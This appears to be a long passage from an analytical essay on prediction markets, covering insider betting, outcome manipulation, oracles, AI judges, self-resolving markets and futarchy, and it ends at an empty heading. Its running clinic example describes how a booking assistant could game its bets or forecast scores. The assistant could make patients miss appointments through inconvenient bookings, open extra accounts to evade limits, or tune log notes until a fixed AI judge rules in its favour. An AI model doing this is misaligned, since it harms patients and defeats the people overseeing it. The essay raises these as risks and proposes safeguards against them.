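### Betting on a secret

In April 2026 US prosecutors charged a soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, over bets on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he had helped plan the secret operation since early December, and bet about $33,000 on Polymarket that events such as Maduro's removal would happen by 31 January. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made about $410,000. The Nightly's *US soldier charged with using classified information to bet* reports that he placed 13 bets, the last one the day before the raid.

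The Public's Radio describes these as the first US criminal charges over bets on a prediction market. ABC News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026) reports that Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that he was gambling, and that the law on commodities trading doesn't cover his bets. Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026) reports that the judge appeared sceptical at an October hearing. She said the core of the alleged crime was a government official's use of classified information, and set the trial for 7 December.

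By the prosecution's figures, Van Dyke paid about 7 cents for every dollar he got back, so traders had thought these events very unlikely. His purchases would have made the price more accurate, which is the purpose of a prediction market, but Maduro could also have taken the more accurate price as a warning. If the charges are true, a soldier taking part in the raid had also bet money that it would happen before the end of January.

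The clinic, by contrast, wants people with inside information to trade, including the nurse who privately rings forgetful patients. If it banned them, only people who know nothing about its patients could trade. But the people who know most about an outcome can often change it, as the nurse could by no longer ringing those patients.

### A bettor who runs the booking system

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled this problem for markets inside companies. Their traders bet on an event, such as a project finishing on time, and each can make it more or less likely at some cost. Those who have bet on the event try to bring it about, and those who have bet against it try to prevent it. In their example with two equally cautious traders, each keeps tampering until the cost of a little more effort equals

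(π − p) / A,

where π is the trader's belief, p is the price and A measures how much the trader dislikes risk. A negative answer means working against the event. The gap between belief and price is also the trader's reason to bet in the first place, so a bigger disagreement produces both bigger bets and more tampering.

If the assistant puts the probability at 0.80 and the manager puts it at 0.30, the price in this model is about 0.57. The assistant's incentive to raise missed appointments is 0.23/A, and the manager's incentive to lower them is 0.27/A. If tampering is equally hard for both, much of their effort cancels out, but the manager tries slightly harder and the event becomes less likely. The model leaves out pride and any difference in how easily each party can interfere.

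The clinic's manager could easily influence the outcome. Suppose that without interference, patients would miss an average of 160 of 1,000 appointments, with a standard deviation of about 12. The chance of more than 150 missed appointments is then about 0.79. If the manager privately phones patients and brings in 15 who would have stayed at home, the average falls to 145 and the chance falls to about 0.32, which moves it from roughly the assistant's forecast to very close to the manager's.

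These calls would help the fifteen patients. But the clinic would conclude that people turn up without reminders and might end the calls permanently, leaving nobody to phone forgetful patients. An assistant that tried to make patients miss appointments would harm them immediately. It could offer them inconvenient times, book them months ahead, or move appointments at short notice, and each choice might look reasonable by itself.

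Replacing the bet with a score doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the outcome. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only when the forecaster can't affect the event. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, an assistant that honestly reports 0.80 has an expected score of −50. If it can make the event 98% likely and then report 0.98, its expected score rises to about −10, and its report is still honest. It would do equally well by making the event only 2% likely and reporting 0.02, since the rule rewards predictability in either direction. An assistant could learn to do this without anyone intending it, if its developer trained it on the accuracy of its forecasts while it was also making the bookings.

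### Comparing the remedies

Position limits cap how many contracts each party can hold, which limits how much they can gain by tampering. In the Kelly bet described earlier, the manager sold 101 contracts, and the fifteen successful phone calls would raise the manager's expected winnings by about $47. With a limit of ten contracts, the calls would raise them by less than $5. But a limit also reduces what an honest trader can earn by correcting a false price, and it doesn't stop a party from tampering out of pride. The limit has to apply to all the accounts one party controls, or an assistant could get around it by opening more.

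A related proposal, from Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, is to limit how far each trade can move the price. They consider a manipulator who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about losing money. In their model, the manipulator's best strategy is to trade like someone who has just received very good news. If the clinic allowed each party one trade, moving the price by at most ten points, the manager could push the price from 0.60 to 0.50 but not below the threshold. An honest manager who had just learned about the nurse's calls would face the same limit.

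Disclosure works better against false prices. If traders know who is selling and what that person wants, they can allow for it, as they do in Hanson and Oprea's model. Polymarket records trades on a public ledger, which allowed Dai and his co-authors to trace the profits from manipulation even though the accounts didn't carry real names. The clinic can go further by publishing both parties' trades under their names and recording who changed each booking and when. That record won't show a call from the manager's own phone, though. The experiment by Choo and his co-authors also suggests that drawing attention to possible manipulation could make people distrust unmanipulated prices.

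Outside traders are the natural remedy for a false price because they can profit from correcting it. A chain of clinics could invite managers at other branches to trade, and could pay them a little to study the records. Outsiders are much less useful against tampering with the outcome. If they expect the manager to ring fifteen patients, they will trade at about $0.32, and the clinic will have an accurate forecast of a quarter in which the manager secretly replaced the reminder calls. But the clinic had asked what would happen without those calls.

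Changing what the contract pays would also reduce the incentive to tamper. The clinic's contract pays $1 or nothing, so in a close quarter a single appointment can decide whether it pays. Suppose it instead paid nothing if patients missed 10% of appointments, $1 if they missed 20%, and a proportional amount in between. Fifteen fewer missed appointments would then lower the payment by 15 cents per contract, compared with an expected 47 cents under the original terms. The proportional contract would suit a clinic whose losses rise gradually with missed appointments better than one that loses $10,000 once missed appointments pass 15%.

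Keeping the parties away from the outcome is more effective than any of these measures. US law requires that a contract listed on an exchange be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", as Dai and his co-authors note, and a bet between two parties who can both change the number of missed appointments would fail that test. During the quarter the bet covers, the clinic could give the bookings to a receptionist with no stake in the result, or to a separate program that follows fixed rules. If the assistant has to keep booking, the clinic could freeze the assistant's rules beforehand and have someone compare a sample of its bookings with the previous quarter's.

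The clinic can't stop the manager from phoning patients, but it can change the contract. As written, both sides get their stakes back if the reminder calls restart, so a manager who expected to lose could cancel the bet by restarting them. The contract should say that any private reminder counts as a breach, and that a party who interferes with attendance forfeits their stake. The manager could still restart the calls openly if patients were coming to harm, and both sides would get their stakes back if someone without a stake agreed that the reason was genuine.

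## Who settles the bet, and what to do when nobody can check

Keeping both parties away from the booking system protects the outcome, but somebody still has to read the appointment log and make a ruling. Suppose that ruling is wrong 17% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. If the event has probability p, the contract pays with probability

0.83p + 0.17(1 − p).

The assistant, at 0.80, would then value the contract at about $0.70, and the manager, at 0.30, would value it at about $0.37. A ruling in the assistant's favour would support its forecast over the manager's by 1.9 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 if rulings were always right. If the ruling were no better than a coin toss, both would value the contract at $0.50, and the ruling would give no evidence about whose forecast was better.

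### Official sources, exchange staff and token holders

Whoever or whatever settles the bet is called the oracle. The simplest oracle is a source named in the contract in advance, such as the booking log in the clinic's contract. Everyone knows what will decide the bet, but the source may be late or wrong. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

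Someone can also tamper with the source. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before settlement, the map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid the "yes" side, and the Russian advance then vanished from the map. The institute said the change was unapproved, and it fired a staff member. The clinic could guard against this by having someone outside it save a copy of the log every week.

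Kalshi's own staff settle its contracts. They check the outcome against sources named beforehand, and a committee handles unclear cases. This is quick, and traders know who is responsible, but they have to trust the exchange. One contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience was to settle when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the preliminary number, so traders who had forecast the audience correctly lost their bets.

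Polymarket has used a system called UMA, which relies on a vote when people disagree. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. If a dispute continues, the owners of a cryptocurrency, also called UMA, vote on it in secret over two to four days. Those who vote with the minority lose tokens to the majority. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that a contract had reached the last stage after traders challenged two proposed "yes" rulings.

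Voters are therefore paid for agreeing with each other. When the facts are clear, the truth is the obvious answer to agree on, and token holders have a further reason to vote truthfully because they want traders to keep trusting the system. When the facts are unclear, a voter who privately thinks "yes" but expects most others to say "no" should vote "no" to get paid.

UMA's designers intend the tokens needed to corrupt a vote to cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting it. But an attacker still owns the tokens after the vote, so the attack costs only as much as they fall in value. Suppose someone buys $50 million of tokens, forces through a false ruling, and sells after the token has lost 40% of its value. The attack costs $20 million and is profitable if the false ruling raises the attacker's winnings by more than that. Someone who already owns many tokens doesn't need to buy any,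 and large holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

Capturing a vote can also be much cheaper than this. In early 2025, token holders decided that an apparent US-Ukraine minerals agreement didn't count as a deal. The following month, according to Astral Codex Ten, a group of "yes" holders waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were likely to vote, then made the same claim again. Two minutes before the vote closed, a Polymarket employee recommended "no". Voters nearly always follow these recommendations because they expect each other to, but they no longer had time to switch. Polymarket saw which way the vote was going and changed its recommendation to "yes", which won with 99%. The 99% shows only that the voters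 correctly guessed how the others would vote.

### The Venezuelan election and Zelensky's suit

Traders bet more than $6 million on Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024. The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and a consensus of credible reporting pointed to the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González. Traders disagreed about whether official information or credible reporting should decide the contract. UMA's token holders ruled for González. Critics said that UMA had ignored the rules and that traders' money had been stolen, and one called the system judge, jury and executioner.

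The trouble began well before the vote, because traders were pricing two different events. Suppose they thought Maduro had a 90% chance of being declared the winner but only a 30% chance of getting the most votes. If they also thought either standard was equally likely to decide the contract, its price would have been $0.60, which matches neither probability. A reader who wanted to know how Venezuelans would vote couldn't have worked out the 30% from that price.

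The other dispute was over the word "suit". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had vowed not to wear one until the war was over, and usually dressed in military style. Traders bet on whether he would wear one, and estimates of the total range from over $100 million to over $200 million. When he wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral in 2025, most news organisations declined to call it a suit, and the token holders ruled "no". He then wore an outfit to a NATO summit that the BBC and the *New York Post*, among others, did call a suit. The first proposed ruling was "yes", but token holders disputed it, changed sides several times, and settled on "no" after what Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* describes as nine days of disputes. A well-known menswear commentator told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit.

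That ruling is hard to call wrong, because the voters were supposed to respect both their earlier decision and how the press used the word, and the two now conflicted. But the voters were token holders who could also have bet on the contract, so traders couldn't tell whether they had voted honestly or for profit. A year later, a similar dispute arose over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

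Such disputes are rare on the exchanges. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month, so a 1.5% dispute rate means roughly fifteen challenges a month. Alexander considers the minerals contract the only real breakdown among the cases he examined. The clinic should expect a higher rate, because its bets start from a disagreement and the loser may want to prolong it.

The clinic can check its contract for problems in advance by trying it on old records. If two people separately classify 200 of last quarter's appointments and disagree about three, about 15 in every 1,000 will be borderline, which is enough to decide a close bet.

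### AI systems as oracles

A vote of token holders is too elaborate for a dispute about reminder calls, and a language model could read the log in seconds. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten web sources, published no later than a day after the outcome. The models voted separately in one arrangement, while in the other they read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote.

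The models voted separately, with confident answers counting for more, and the result matched Kalshi's ruling 83% of the time. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 59%. Agreement was highest on sports and finance, at about 93%, compared with 79% on politics and 58% on questions about companies. Because the study used Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers, a model that gave the corrected Oscars figure would have been marked wrong.

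The study sorts the errors into five types.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | No source mentioned that Glen Powell was hosting *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models said he hadn't. |
| Confusion about time | The sources contained only old forecasts of the S&P 500, and the models took the lack of actual prices as a sign that the index had not reached the stated level. |
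| Invention | The question was whether the word "star" appears in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, but one model decided it was about a performer called Star. |
| Shared bias | The sources implied Medicaid cuts above the contract's threshold, but all three models said "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. |
| Persuasion | A model with the right answer gave it up after reading a confident argument for the wrong one. |

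Several of these errors come from treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened. If a receptionist at the clinic forgot to log a patient's arrival, an AI oracle would probably count the appointment as missed, which would favour the assistant. Newer models would misread fewer sources, but they still couldn't detect a visit that nobody recorded.

When the models discussed the questions, accuracy fell to 76%. The study attributes this to persuasion, but its own figures don't support that explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, far too few to explain a drop of seven points. Models that agreed before any discussion were right only 80% of the time in this arrangement, compared with 88% in the other, so most of the drop came before the discussion. The different prompts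 used in the two arrangements may be the reason. The discussion didn't help, but the study is weak evidence that it reduced accuracy.

Its most useful finding is that agreement between models can help decide when to ask a person. On the 47% of questions where all three models agreed and were confident, they were right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. The clinic could let models settle the cases where they all confidently agree and send the others to the manager of another clinic.

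### Fixing the judge in advance

In an article for a16z crypto, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes that each contract specify the exact model version that will settle it, along with the prompt and sources the model will use. A public blockchain would store these choices so that nobody could alter them after trading began. Hall argues that a model owns no tokens and can't take a bribe, and that traders who dislike the chosen model can stay out of the market. He concedes that somebody could plant stories in the sources or, with much more effort, in the model's training data. He thinks traders can tolerate predictable mistakes by a model because they can adjust the price to allow for them.

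That would be fair to the traders, but the manager would again get a forecast of the judge's ruling as well as of the patients' behavior. Fixing the judge would also let people practice on a copy of it. An assistant that writes notes in the booking log could try a thousand wordings and keep the one that gets a favorable ruling. The clinic could prevent this by showing the judge only the times when patients booked, cancelled and arrived.

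The assistant can predict the judge's rulings most easily when both run on the same model, because it can consider how it would decide the case. The manager can't do this without access to the judge, so the clinic should let both parties try test cases on the judge before they bet.

A judge that uses the same model as the assistant will also tend to make the same mistakes. If the assistant would misread 18 outcomes in every 100, a judge with the same model and evidence would repeat nearly all of those errors, and so confirm them instead of catching them. A different company's model would still repeat many of them. In the oracle study, when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong between 63% and 77% of the time, which would mean 11 to 14 of the 18 errors. The manager should be able to appeal to a person, who should see the log before hearing how either model interpreted it.

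### Paying traders by what a later trader thinks

Suppose the manager and the assistant disagree about whether last year's reminder calls prevented any strokes. No oracle can check this, because nobody can observe the same year without the calls. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays traders without anyone learning the answer.

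Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last trader's forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. A trader who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

b[r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

If the last forecast, r, were 1 or 0, this would be the payment in Hanson's market. With b = 100, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.80 gains $12 if the last forecast is 0.75 and loses $36 if it is 0.40. The last few traders receive a flat fee because too few people follow them to judge their forecasts.

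Reporting honestly can be the assistant's best strategy because the last trader will know everything that earlier traders revealed, and more. Suppose the assistant believes the probability is 0.80. Later information might move the last trader's forecast above or below that, but if the assistant expected her forecast to be higher or lower on average, it should already have changed its own. Its best guess of her forecast is therefore 0.80, and it does best by reporting that number.

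But the last trader also learns from the assistant's forecast. Payments are larger when she ends up nearly certain, so the assistant may gain by exaggerating. If it says 0.95 and this raises her forecast to 0.90 on average, it expects $35, compared with $19 if it is honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by requiring enough informed traders in between that no one person has much influence on the last forecast. By their formula, if each trader has a clue that is right 70% of the time, 45 later traders are enough to guarantee that a false forecast shifts the expected last one by at most a percentage point. If the clues are right 80% of the time, 21 are enough. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the clinic has perhaps a dozen people who know anything useful. Adding copies of the assistant wouldn't help, because the proof requires each trader's clue to be independent of the others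 once the truth is given.

Even with enough traders, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. It pays if everyone expects everyone else to be honest, but traders might instead try to match what they expect others to say. If the assistant believes the probability is 0.80 but expects later traders to repeat a popular view of 0.30, it earns most by saying 0.30. Srinivasan and colleagues answer that traders who all repeat the same forecast earn nothing, because none of them improves on the last, so they would do better to be honest. This is a good reason for a group to prefer honesty, but a single trader who expects the others to follow the crowd still can't gain by being honest alone.

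The danger would be smaller if traders expected an occasional real check. The clinic could use the market for twenty questions that are expensive to investigate, then pick two at random, investigate them properly, and use the results in place of the last forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues say that their design still needs testing on real traders, and that experiments with related schemes have had mixed results.

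### Paying for evidence

A price doesn't reveal why traders believe what they do, and the manager may need the reasons more than the price. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose paying for both in *Evidence Markets*. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at some task, where a piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Gensyn, the company where two of them work, imagines a lawyer who gets paid for submitting a contract clause that one model misreads and another understands, without betting on either model.

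The market is Hanson's, except that b falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who moves the forecast for the eventual outcome from q₀ to q, and whose evidence lowers b from b₀ to b₁, receives

b₁ ln q − b₀ ln q₀.

If the lawyer leaves the forecast at 0.50 and her clause lowers b from 100 to 90, she receives 10 × ln 2, or about $7, whatever the outcome. If the forecast had already reached 0.95, she would expect only about $2, so the expected payment for evidence is highest when the forecast is at 0.50. The sponsor still can't lose more than $69 on a question with two answers.

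When no outside event can settle the question, the market settles it using a set number of pieces of evidence. Once they have arrived, it calculates the share θ that supports each answer and draws the winner at random, with chances proportional to e^(θ/τ). A larger τ makes the draw more random. If 70% of the evidence supports one of two answers and 30% supports the other, the first wins with probability 0.88 when τ is 0.2, and 0.60 when τ is 1.

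The randomness discourages people from hiding evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how far a trader can shift the expected result by withholding it. For someone who holds 10 of the 100 pieces, the limit is 25 percentage points when τ is 0.2 and 5 points when τ is 1. But the rule that best discourages withholding also produces prices near 0.50, even when the evidence strongly favors one side. They respond that people should look at the evidence itself and treat the draw as a way of paying for it. That is reasonable, but the clinic then couldn't read the price as the probability that a claim is true.

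The proof also assumes that traders already have their evidence and choose only how much of it to reveal. In practice, someone who has bet on one model will look for questions that the other gets wrong. The resulting collection could be badly skewed even if every question in it is fair.

Somebody also has to reject evidence that is false, irrelevant or duplicated. Other traders may have bet on the result, so Hossain and colleagues give the job to a language model. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can stake money and submit a counterargument, but loses the stake if the decision stands. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a single point of failure. An evidence market could help the clinic choose between two booking assistants, provided neither runs on the same model that reviews the evidence.

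### Turning a claim into a game

Because of their logical form, some claims can be settled only one way, and others can't be settled at all. "Bob will die" can be proved true but never false, and the reverse is true of "Bob is immortal." *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) is about claims that can't be proved either way, however long people wait. An example is the claim that some wording of a reminder message works at every clinic that will ever use it. No one could confirm this without testing one wording at endlessly many clinics, or refute it without finding a failure for every possible wording.

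They turn such a claim into a game between two players. The player defending the claim names a wording, or a short list of them. The opponent then names some clinics where the claim should fail. This leaves a claim about particular messages at particular clinics, which somebody can test. A contract on the original claim is the right to play the defending side, priced at what traders will pay for it.

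Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in an idealised market of computer programs, the price approaches $1 if some program defending the claim can beat every opposing program, and $0 if some opposing program can beat every defending program. Otherwise, the price still settles, but not necessarily at the probability that the claim is true. A perfect wording might exist that no program could find. In a real market, the price would also depend on how hard each side is to play. An assistant that is sure a good wording exists but can't produce one will lose the bet, which may be fair if the clinic needs a message to send on Monday.

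The game doesn't cover claims about the past, such as "Bob committed the crime". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that such claims matter because of what they imply about what people can observe, such as whether investigators will find evidence or whether office supplies will go missing if a firm hires Bob. People can bet on those outcomes directly.

### Sorting disputes by how they can be settled

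Before writing a contract, the manager and the assistant should ask who could settle it, and when.

| When and how the answer arrives | Example at the clinic | What to bet on |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and publicly | Will patients miss more than 15% of appointments next quarter? | The event, with a named source and a backup |
| Late | Will fewer of the clinic's diabetic patients lose their sight over ten years? | An early sign, such as missed eye tests this year |
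| Only by an expert's judgement | Was a patient's delayed treatment the clinic's fault? | The ruling of experts chosen beforehand |
| Never | Did last year's calls prevent any strokes? | Related facts that someone can still observe |

When the answer to a question will come late, the clinic can use an early sign to get an answer while it can still act, but the sign may mislead. For example, patients could attend more eye tests and still lose their sight just as often. The parties should therefore state how strongly they think the sign and the outcome are connected, because they may disagree about that too.

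Expert judgement is often reliable but expensive. If a review costs $500 and the clinic has twenty disputes a year, reviewing all of them costs $10,000. The clinic could instead pick two at random, review only those, and multiply their stakes by ten. This would cost $1,000 and keep each party's expected winnings the same. Larger stakes would frighten a manager betting real money, so this works better with play credits. The experts shouldn't know who bet on what. The user's own later opinion could also settle these disputes, although the assistant may be able to influence it.

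When nobody can answer a question about the past, the parties can sometimes bet on a similar question about the future. The clinic can't find out what last year would have been like without the calls, but it can bet on the result of a randomised trial like the one proposed in 1651, as long as it runs the trial before ending the calls for everyone.

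## Futarchy: letting conditional markets choose the action

A randomised trial takes months, and the clinic may have to decide sooner. It could open two markets, one on what will happen if the calls stop and one on what will happen if they continue, and choose the option that the prices indicate will turn out better. Hanson described this method in a 1999 article, *Decision Markets*. In September 2000, he proposed governing a whole country this way and called the system futarchy. A journal published the final version in 2013.

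### How the proposal works

Hanson wants a country to choose its policies in five steps.

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, W, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and agencies calculate it afterwards. Hanson's simplest version averages the square root of GDP over future years, with later years counting a little less. (The square root means that a boom makes up for only part of an equally large slump.)
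2. Someone proposes a policy and pays a fee. Hanson suggests $100,000, with ten times that back if the policy passes.
3. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that pays $W. Trades in one market count only if the policy becomes law, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't.
4. If the price is clearly higher with the policy than without it, and the market in future values doesn't veto it, the policy becomes law.
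5. The exchange cancels every trade in the market for the path not taken and returns the money. The other contracts pay out once the agencies publish W.

The refunds make each price a conditional forecast. Suppose a trader buys at price m in the market that counts only if policy N passes. The trader expects to gain

P(N) × (E[W | N] − m),

where P(N) is the chance that the policy passes and E[W | N] is the welfare the trader expects if it does. This is positive whenever m is below E[W | N], however likely the policy is to pass. A small P(N) shrinks the profit but doesn't change the price at which the trader should stop buying.

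Random trades could make one price slightly higher than the other, so Hanson requires a clear difference. In one example, the gap in each of two consecutive weeks must average at least twice the spread between the best offers to buy and sell. With a one-cent spread, the gap must average at least two cents.

Few policies would pass this test, because most, such as building a new stadium, hardly change a nation's welfare. Hanson suggests that the national markets approve a general rule for deciding on stadiums. Further markets would then decide on each stadium using a local measure, such as its profits.

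He would start with companies. A firm could run two markets in its shares, one where trades stand only if the board dismisses the chief executive by the end of the quarter, and another where they stand only if it doesn't. If the best offer to buy in the "dismiss" market was above the best offer to sell in the "keep" market for 90% of the quarter's last week, the board would have to dismiss the chief executive. Central banks might come next, with markets for raising, lowering and holding interest rates.

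Governments have hardly tried conditional markets. Hanson helped design a planned US government market that would have estimated trends in the Middle East conditional on American policy. The government cancelled it in July 2003, after critics called it "Terrorism Futures".

People can sometimes work out conditional forecasts from ordinary market prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) does this for a US election in which a Democratic candidate, Platner, might drop out. Suppose some news raises his chance of dropping out by 50 percentage points and his party's chance of winning by 5 points. If the news affected the party only through him, then his staying in the race must lower its chance of winning by 5/0.50, or 10 points, which is about what the post estimates. But the same news might have hurt the party in other ways. Hanson's markets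 don't require an assumption about this, because people trade the conditional forecasts directly.

### The same rule at the clinic

The contract the manager and the assistant wrote is half of a decision market, since both sides get their stakes back if the reminder calls restart. The other half would be a contract that pays $1 if patients miss more than 15% of appointments, and counts only if the calls continue. The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that the calls reliably prevent the loss, which this second market would test.

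Write p₀ for the price without the calls and p₁ for the price with them. The calls cost $4,000 a quarter and the loss is L, so they are worth keeping when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > 4,000.

Suppose the loss is $10,000 and the price without the calls is $0.55. If the price with the calls is $0.10, the calls save $4,500 on average and the clinic should keep making them. If it is $0.20, they save only $3,500 and the clinic should stop.

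In the second case, the advantage of stopping is $500, which corresponds to a price gap of only five cents. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, false price changes of that size lasted for weeks. The clinic would be wise to require a clear difference, as Hanson does, and keep the calls unless the prices favour stopping by, say, ten cents or more.

### When the better action has the worse price

Now suppose the clinic's owner treats the two prices only as advice, and the manager still decides. The manager can tell from the bookings whether the next quarter will be quiet or busy, but the traders can't. Half of all quarters are quiet. The manager thinks the calls matter mainly when the clinic is busy, and usually ends them when it's quiet.

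| | Quiet quarter | Busy quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of many missed appointments with calls | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance of many missed appointments without calls | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| How often the manager ends the calls | 90% | 10% |

Ending the calls raises the risk by 0.10 in both kinds of quarter. But a trader who buys the contract without calls knows that it will count mostly in quiet quarters. Nine times out of ten when the calls end, the quarter is quiet, so the contract is worth

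0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.25.

When the calls continue, the quarter is usually busy, so the other contract is worth

0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.55.

Both prices are perfectly calibrated. Ending the calls adds 10 points to the risk, but an owner who reads the prices as the effects of the two choices will conclude that it cuts the risk by 30. If the loss were $60,000, the calls would be worth $6,000 a quarter and cost $4,000, so an owner who followed the market and ended them would lose $2,000 a quarter.

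Statisticians write the chance of A among cases where B happens as P(A | B), and the chance of A if someone makes B happen as P(A | do(B)). *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

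The clinic can remove the error by telling the traders what the manager knows. If the manager announced a quiet quarter before trading closed, the prices would be $0.20 without calls and $0.10 with them. If the manager announced a busy quarter, they would be $0.70 and $0.60. Either way, the gap would be 10 points, which is the true effect of the calls.

### Dynomight's critique and Hanson's replies

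The objection is older than Dynomight's post. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), used a US presidential election to argue that a society governed by futarchy could choose wrongly for this reason. Hanson had included the problem, which he calls decision selection bias, among the weaknesses listed in the slides of an early talk, *Conditional Markets*. His remedies were to let insiders trade, put the market in direct control of the decision, and make the moment of decision clear.

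Dynomight's main contribution was to argue that putting the market in control isn't enough. Imagine two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads. Buyers of contracts on the other coin get their money back.

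A contract on coin B can be worth more than one on coin A, even though A is the better choice, because people who buy B keep most of the gains from good news and avoid the losses from bad news. If other traders find out that B always lands heads, B's buyers are certain to win. If they find out that it always lands tails, B's price collapses, the organiser flips A, and B's buyers get a refund.

A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, turned this into a real market with play money. The organiser would reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of coin B rose to 90%, far above coin A's, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads.

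In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that acting on such a price would be a mistake. But he traced the bias to cases where new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. At the close of Bailey's market, when no more information could arrive, the prices were right. The organiser had used closing prices to decide, so the 90% did no harm.

Dynomight had an answer to this too, which was a market that might close without warning. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes at once, on a 2 the organiser reveals coin B, and otherwise nothing happens. Closing and revealing are equally likely to come first, so the fair price m for coin B before either happens satisfies

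m = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41m),

where the last term is the refund if B turns out to be all tails. This gives m = 0.74. If the market closes first, the organiser will flip coin B, which is the wrong coin. With these odds the mistake costs only one point, but it could cost much more. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being all heads, its price would still be $0.62, and it would still beat a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

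Hanson accepts this example as well, and would hold a new market before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. Waiting would have its own price, so a trader who buys coin B would be betting on a flip today, and what people learn next week couldn't trigger a refund. This seems right, though more markets would need traders.

Dynomight also proves that no better payment formula can help, as long as a low price leads to a refund. Suppose two traders agree about everything that will happen if the clinic goes ahead with a plan, including that it then has a 70% chance of success. But one thinks the plan would succeed 10% of the time in the cases where the market rejects it, and the other thinks 40%. Both get their money back in those cases, so under any such formula the contract is worth the same to both, and nobody can tell from their trades which of them rates the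 plan higher overall.

This limits what people can learn from prices about rejected plans, but it is less clear that it leads to bad choices between plans that are close to winning. One reader of Dynomight's post imagined a market on cancer treatments in which one option is to cut off the patient's left leg. If there is a 1% chance that scans will show this to be the best treatment, it makes sense to buy the contract cheaply and expect a refund. But once the price gets close to winning, buyers may not get that refund, and anyone who thinks the treatment useless should sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are inflated, but the top choice is usually sound.

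The bias can survive even when the market decides. Suppose a chain of clinics lets a market choose whether to buy marble floors for its waiting rooms, and each trader knows something different about next year's income. If they all expect the market to approve the floors only when most traders are optimistic, they will expect higher profits "if we buy the floors" than "if we don't", even though the floors are a waste of money. The market then approves the floors because of the higher price, which confirms the expectation. Hanson's advice on timing should limit this, because traders who can see the final prices just before the decision will learn very little from the decision. It won't help if some traders hold back what they know until the last minute, so he would pay more for information just before that point.

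Hanson also thinks that selection bias seldom changes which option looks best. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* imagines a board that knows exactly what its shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Hanson designed one case in which the market wrongly favours keeping the chief executive, then drew many others in which it gives the right advice. But the clinic's manager did nothing unusual, and managers often act on information that outsiders can't see. For advisory markets, it seems sensible to follow Dynomight's recommendation and treat conditional prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

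### Profiting by steering the decision

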